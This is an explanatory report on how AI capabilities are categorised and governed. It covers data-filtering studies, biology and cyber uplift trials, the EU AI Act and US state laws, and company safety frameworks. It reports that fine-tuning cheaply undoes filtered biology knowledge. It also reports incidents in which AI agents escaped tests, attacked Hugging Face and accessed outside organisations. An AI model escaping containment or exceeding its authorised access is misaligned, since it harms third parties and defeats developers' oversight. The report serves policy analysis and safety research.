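In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of identical design, some on ordinary text and some on text without dual-use biology. Their software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a less strict version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless.

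O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, which experts had written as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. The unfiltered model answered about half correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models did poorly, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the missing subject when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about it, more than ten times what the best safeguards applied after training could withstand.

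Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens and kept the rest of each document, because models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

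The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents reduced the equivalent computing power by a factor of only about 30. On two medical exams, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. On a more sensitive measure, how well a model predicts research articles, removing more medical text also weakened performance in biology somewhat, though less than dropping whole documents did.

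Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, so their lack of medical knowledge did not stop them from recognising which questions to refuse.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering depends on good labels, which are expensive. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. They tried to reduce the effect of labelling mistakes.

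Their method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. When a text is clearly about biology, only the reserved part learns from it. When a text is clearly about something else, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unclear cases train the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved part's parameters to zero. The method tolerates bad labels because an unlabelled biology text still mostly changes the reserved part.

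Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the model lost more biology knowledge than models trained on filtered text. The removal was about as durable as filtering. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 to 92 million for the filtered models and 13 million for a standard method of erasing knowledge after training.

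Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this approach can also produce two models from one training run. A company could give vetted virologists the complete model and everyone else the reduced one. A safety category could then apply to only one version, even though the two would be nearly identical.

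Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn from chains of amino acids much as a language model learns from words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. The team trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models achieved 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. Most of the loss was in a single family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none.

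| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Subject removed | Loss in that subject | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Dual-use biology | Low scores on questions related to weapons | None observed |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Exam scores close to guessing | None noticeable on exams, some in predicting biology articles |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Greater than with filtering, at equal general performance | 6% more computing power for the same general performance |
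| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | About two thirds of the gain from larger models in predicting mutations | Almost none on non-viral proteins |

Hazardous biological knowledge correlates closely with general ability across finished models, but the two can be separated, because a model trained without text about a subject can stay poor at it and still improve at other things.

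The models were small, however, and leading commercial models are almost certainly much larger. A more capable model might infer missing facts from related ones. So far, studies by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues have found that filtering had more effect on larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues cite another study with the same result for language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But all of these models are far below the scale at which a model might make such inferences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that it is still unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice.

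Removal is also cheap to reverse for anyone who has the weights and the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance with less than $80 of computing time. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Because a safeguard can be ten times as durable as its rivals and still cost so little to break, filtering works much better as a barrier to casual misuse than as a reason to remove a model from a hazard category permanently.

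### Why a skill is harder to remove than a subject

Biology suits these methods because it has its own vocabulary. A list of keywords finds most papers about viruses, and a model can do most office work without having read them. Finding security flaws, by contrast, largely consists of reading code closely, working out what the programmer assumed, and checking whether the assumption holds, which is also how people fix ordinary bugs. Even if a developer deleted every article about hacking, a model could still become good at it through general training in code and reasoning. None of the four experiments tried to remove a skill of this kind.

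Practical biology may be closer to such a skill than biology exams suggest. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan molecular cloning, the routine work of joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. The models could handle many of the individual steps and rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. But they failed to combine the steps into a working plan, often because of an error an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check.

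GPT-6 Astra passed only 27% of the time on a single attempt at 50 protocol tasks, but with ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of them at least once. An expert could pick out the plan that works, but a novice might not be able to. If the models lack careful planning and checking, developers will probably add those skills while improving something else, such as accounting software. Filtering biology papers from training data would not prevent that, though a model that had never learned basic biology would presumably still have trouble with the individual steps.

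A model can also use information it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

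A model's capabilities include what it can do when competently equipped, for example with a search engine. A company that hosts a filtered model can control what its search tool returns, so a lower safety category might be reasonable for that product. A lower category would be harder to justify for published weights, since users can connect the model to any source they like.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

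By early 2025, AI models were doing extremely well on biology tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and written by one of the leaders of the trial described below. A safety category based on such questions would easily have included o3.

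Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helped people in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

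Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

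The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes, the trial could not settle much, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about bioweapons. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

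Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group.

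After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the tasks in a single statistical model. The model estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after the fact, it is better evidence against a very large effect than for a small one.

Forecasts made before the result was known overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much the models would help them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% completion without AI and 27% with it.

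### Bad advice and unskilled hands

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. This fits the finding that participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to require this kind of skill.

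Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on cloning, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA. That choice requires a computer but no manual skill, so a good model should have been able to help.

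The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, which would put the success rate for the manual part at 21%. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the manual part was 41%.

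Some of those who chose wrongly would no doubt have failed in the lab anyway. Still, the trial's disappointing result seems to be partly due to the limitations of 2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

The users also limited what the trial could show. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Experts might get more out of the same model, or might need it less. Hong and colleagues also made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks, so even the few who finished hadn't shown they could build a virus on their own.

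Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. The trial gives this argument some support, because many beginners learned to grow cells. But more than nine in ten beginners could not complete three basic tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and no need to hide their work.

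### Trials at a computer

AI has helped novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus.

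The Institute also mentions internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures, and the link between use and success might arise because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder. Still, these studies make it less certain that Hong and colleagues have settled the matter.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models yet. Reflection, an AI company, has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Before releasing its Beam model, the company ran a small exercise to estimate marginal risk, in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. One person in the Kimi group earned about 85% of that group's combined score. Without that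 person, the comparison would have looked very different, and Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant.

The closest later trial concerns hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, gave 157 people a series of security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. (This is Jair Aguirre, not the physicist who proposed tiers for general-purpose AI.) In most cases, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical experience. It helped novices most with the opening questions, much as it had helped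 beginners in the laboratory get started.

Hacking also shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. The participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and within weeks of the trial's end Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which was far better at finding software flaws. A person who can hand the whole task to an agent needs much less skill than one who has to follow a model's advice. Biology has changed more slowly in this way so far, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

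### What a biology category would predict

"Dangerous biology capability" can mean knowledge of the subject, which is fairly distinct. Researchers can measure that knowledge and remove much of it from a small model without damaging the model's other abilities. The term can also mean the ability to guide a project from an idea to a working virus. That ability is much less distinct because it also depends on planning, information from outside the model, and the person doing the lab work.

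The category also indicates what people can do on paper better than what they can do in a laboratory. The same generation of models that outscored virologists made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the trial's central tasks. But the trial could have missed a large effect, so a regulator shouldn't treat the null result as proof of safety.

Many of the exams are no longer useful even for comparing models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark questions no longer provide useful information about what new models can do. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are more relevant to real risks. A threshold based on the easier questions would put almost every new model in the same category.

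Better evidence takes longer to produce. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. The detailed explanation of the models' mistakes followed in November. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running a new trial about every six months to check what the exam scores mean, as well as pilot studies of whether AI helps experts. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. A developer planning to release a model next month will have exam results and perhaps a small planning exercise, and will have to interpret them using laboratory trials of much older models.

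## How the law classifies products, models and companies

Lawmakers can't wait for an eight-week laboratory trial each time a company releases a model, so they base rules on facts that an official can look up. The European Union's AI Act bases one set of rules on a product's stated purpose and another largely on the computing power used to train a model. Several American states have instead written rules that apply to large AI developers.

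### Products with a stated purpose

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated uses of AI rather than the technology itself, as Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. It would have placed strict duties on a system that screened job applicants but not on a spam filter. The law that entered into force in 2024 kept most of that structure.

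Under the EU AI Act, a system's category depends mainly on its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Officials look for that use in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so these materials can help decide which duties apply.

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Chatbots mostly have to tell people they are AI, and the remaining systems have few or no duties. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses that includes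 hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement.

Under these rules, the email assistant from the opening example has almost no duties. The symptom checker would probably be high-risk, because EU law treats most software that informs a diagnosis as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The code scanner is on neither list, although finding security flaws is the most dangerous of the three abilities. The drafters were mainly thinking of systems that treat people unfairly or fail at a safety-critical job, and a code scanner that works well does neither.

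The Act also covers changes of purpose. A company that starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. Its role is much like the integrator's in engineering. The same gap remains, because the Act places no duties on private users, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pains.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Taken literally, that ban covers systems based on what they produce, regardless of their makers' stated purpose.

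### When a chatbot acts like a medical device

American law on medical devices also depends on intended use. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors. Among other conditions, the doctor must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

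In 2025 Gary Weissman and colleagues tested whether general chatbots stay on the unregulated side of that line. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support output*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 the relevant guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told them to comply with it, and asked for help in a range of clinical situations. The models' final answers on preventive care stayed within the limits. In emergencies too urgent for a doctor to check the reasoning, all of GPT-4's answers and about half of Llama 3's amounted to what the FDA would call a device.

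At the time, the FDA had not authorised any language model for this kind of decision support. The study covered only two models, both now old, and didn't measure whether their advice was good. But it showed that a maker's stated purpose did not determine what the product did, even when that purpose was repeated to the model as an instruction.

The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, mostly by relaxing it for software that doctors use. For example, the agency said it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The revision did not create a category for general-purpose chatbots. A product that offers patients a specific diagnosis is still a device in principle, and whether a chatbot is such a product still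 depends on its maker's intent.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the same month. Users can connect their medical records to it, and OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA doesn't have to accept such statements, since it can infer intent from the circumstances of a sale. But under its rules, a company's knowledge that doctors use a device in an unapproved way does not by itself prove intent. A regulator that treated the whole chatbot as a device would need evidence about every medical question a patient might ask, and would be applying medical rules to a product that people also use to write marketing emails.

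The FDA normally authorises a device for a specific use, so Weissman and colleagues suggested that regulators might need new methods for systems with a broad range of uses. Classifying products by intended purpose still works well when a company openly sells a symptom checker, but it works badly when a company profits from medical questions without inviting them.

### How models got their own rules

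Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, writes that the institute and others pointed out the same gap in the EU proposal in August 2021. The draft sorted systems by use, but general-purpose models could serve all the uses. Slovenia, which then chaired negotiations among the member states, suggested treating these models separately that November, and France developed the idea in 2022. The member states agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems late that year, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023, the European Parliament added a tiered scheme for foundation models, another name for general-purpose models.

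The use-based view nearly prevailed anyway. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lay in applications rather than in the technology, as Ng had told the US Senate that year, and proposed codes of conduct for developers. The negotiators settled on binding duties in December.

Providers of general-purpose models must now document their models, give other developers the information they need to build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models have only the copyright and summary duties, unless the model carries "systemic risk". All providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

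A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter comes closer than the Act does to setting capability categories. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers in terms of what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached.

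### The systemic-risk category

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these capabilities and can spread widely through products built on the model. The risk must also be one that could significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

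Whether a model has high-impact capabilities therefore depends on how it compares with other models. A model that led the field in 2024 may no longer match the most advanced models, even if it can do as much damage as before. The definition is better suited to regulating marginal risk than to labeling hazards.

The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in the systemic-risk category if technical evaluations, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. The Commission can also put a model in the category on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

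The Commission bases its own decisions on the criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its access to tools. They also include the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A model can therefore qualify because it is popular, which is close to Ng's proposal to sort chat systems by their number of users.

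These criteria apply only to models with "significant generality". A model that could only design viruses would fall outside the systemic-risk rules, however well it did so. The Act lacks the exception that Aguirre made for such a system.

Developers can estimate how many operations they will need before training begins:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That required 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) operations, or about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold of 10^25. A 70-billion-parameter version trained on 15 trillion tokens would require about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Operations spent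 on later fine-tuning, or on generating artificial training text, also count towards the total.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to argue in that notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the argument must concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

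Like an NIH risk group, the threshold sets a default that evidence can change. A laboratory can base its case on the particular work it plans to do, but an AI provider has to show that a very capable general-purpose model lacks dangerous abilities.

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Nobody can test a model before it exists. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives this as a reason for early notice, since developers have to plan large training runs well in advance. Computing power is also easy to count and hard to fake on a large scale. A threshold of 10^25 operations spares small companies from expensive tests, because a company that cannot afford that much computing will not reach it.

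Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a careful version of this case in a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds. They treat computing power as a first filter for selecting models for closer examination, and they advise against using it alone to decide which precautions a model needs. The EU threshold mostly fits that advice. Models above it must be evaluated, and the results affect what their developers must do.

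Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in another 2024 paper that the relationship between computing power and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better training data and methods can make a small model outperform an older one many times its size. A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which doesn't increase the computing power used in training. Both developments have probably weakened the close link between computing power and general ability seen in early-2024 models.

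The threshold was also still 10^25 operations in the consolidated text of July 2026, although Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect technical progress, much as American officials repeatedly raised the limit on exported computers. Raising the threshold would free some older models from the rules, while lowering it would cover efficient new ones but burden more companies. No single number can both free the older models and cover the new ones, so the Act's other routes into the category matter more as computing power becomes a less reliable measure of capability.

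The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has been working on alternatives to counting operations. A Commission question-and-answer document cites the Centre's research as a source for future guidance on general-purpose models. Reports the Centre published in 2025 examined a model's reach and its results on safety benchmarks as possible criteria. Another considered when a modified model's behaviour has changed enough for it to count as a new model. All of these are more closely related to harm than a count of operations, but they are available only once the model exists, and a company could influence a benchmark score more easily than its total of operations.

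### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test models, order corrections and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under an implementing regulation (EUR-Lex), access for an evaluation may include a model's weights. Providers have until August 2027 to make models placed on the market before August 2025 comply.

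The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two kinds of request. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Office also questioned more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, asking about those summaries and about copyright.

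Much of the attention since then has gone to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies further questions in early November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

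In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Nobody has yet been fined, and the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

### Models that never leave the company

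These cases may depend on whether the Act covers a model before anyone outside the company can use it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. The Act applies its duties to general-purpose models that a provider places on the market and exempts research, testing and development before that point.

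The preamble makes the law harder to interpret. The passage that Mishcon de Reya reproduces excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the one after that excludes models used solely for research before release. A court could use any of the three sentences to interpret the binding articles, though a preamble creates no duties by itself.

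Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act covers models used only internally. The law firm Weil tells companies that these models are generally out of scope, unless they are essential to a product or affect individuals. Pistillo argues that the Act does apply to internal use, unless a company developed and used the system solely for scientific research. A summary of that argument from Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, adds that leading developers connect their models to tools before staff use them. The model is then part of a system in service, which the Act may treat as being on the market. This argument is reasonable for staff in Paris but less convincing for staff in San Francisco, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union".

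Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays two views, reported by Euronews, on whether the EU AI Act applies to development and testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it "very clearly doesn't apply". A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

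The comparison works against the Commission in one respect, because biosafety rules apply while the virus is still in the freezer. If the Act applied only after an escape, a developer would learn that it had owed a risk assessment only when it was too late for the assessment to help. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That makes more sense as policy but depends on the broader reading of the law. Korzekwa's objection that product safety rules assume harm begins after release is now a practical problem for the Act, which partly follows that model.

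### American laws aimed at developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids this problem by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models, as quoted by Pistillo. The law still classifies companies by the models they train, since a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. But most duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, and protect employees who report dangers.

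SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risks it addresses as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. This definition excludes a biased hiring tool, which the EU would classify as high-risk, regardless of how many people the tool rejects.

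New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. An earlier version would have forbidden them to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

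| Measure | Status | Main duties or promises |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published framework, registration, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
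| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026 |

The White House accord applies to named companies rather than to models. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by the end of January. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so a rule for developers of frontier models might well have left it out. The accord took effect much faster than any of the laws, but it contains no penalties and covers only the companies that signed it.

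### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for this approach in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They think the law should focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, instead of on single models or uses. The rules could apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development reaches a set amount, perhaps $1 billion.

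Many of the risks come from how a company works. A developer decides who can copy the weights, how closely staff monitor agents during tests, and whether anyone may delay a launch. A rule about one model affects these decisions only indirectly, and it has to be applied again when the company updates the model or combines it with another. Bank regulators similarly examine a bank's controls and reserves as well as its individual loans. In the Hugging Face attack, how OpenAI ran its tests mattered at least as much as the abilities of any one model, and the company was easy to identify even while lawyers were arguing about whether the model was on the market.

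A company-based trigger also spares a university or small start-up that crosses a computing threshold as hardware gets cheaper. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that supports strong enforcement of the EU rules, likewise wants regulators to focus on the few providers of the most capable models.

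A company's revenue and spending are only loosely connected to the danger it poses. In 2025 the start-up Safe Superintelligence raised funds at a valuation of $32 billion without a product to sell, so a test based on revenue would have missed it. A test based on spending would do better, but it would still miss a small team that removes the safeguards from another developer's published model weights. A state also can't easily supervise a foreign company that publishes its weights and has no office there.

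Large companies may also find such rules easier to comply with than their future competitors do. A firm near the threshold has a reason to stay below it or to move its research into a separate business, which is why California counts affiliates' revenue. A company can also describe an excellent safety department in its documents without having one in practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Illinois will rely on outside auditors to do this, although the auditors will need some standard to judge a company against.

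To judge whether a company's precautions meet that standard, a supervisor has to know what its models can do, just as a bank examiner has to know something about a bank's loans. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

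## How AI companies apply capability thresholds

California lets developers choose their own thresholds, which appear in safety frameworks. In these documents, a company states what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies have followed. Of the rules now in use, these thresholds come closest to a safety category for a capability. But the company that writes a threshold also runs the tests, judges the results and can change the wording.

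### From a feared attack to a safeguard

A threshold starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. One threat model in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. An AI model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" them make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

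The company then tests the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes automated exams, sessions in which experts looked for dangerous abilities, and trials in which people planned biological work with the model's help. For much of this testing, testers used a version without safeguards and gave it search tools to find out what the model could do, even if it would normally refuse.

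No single test determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer weighs the test results and makes the final decision. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold, but it could leave the question open because it was able to apply the safeguards either way, and it did. The safeguards include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations as they happen), exemptions for trusted users, and protection against theft of the weights.

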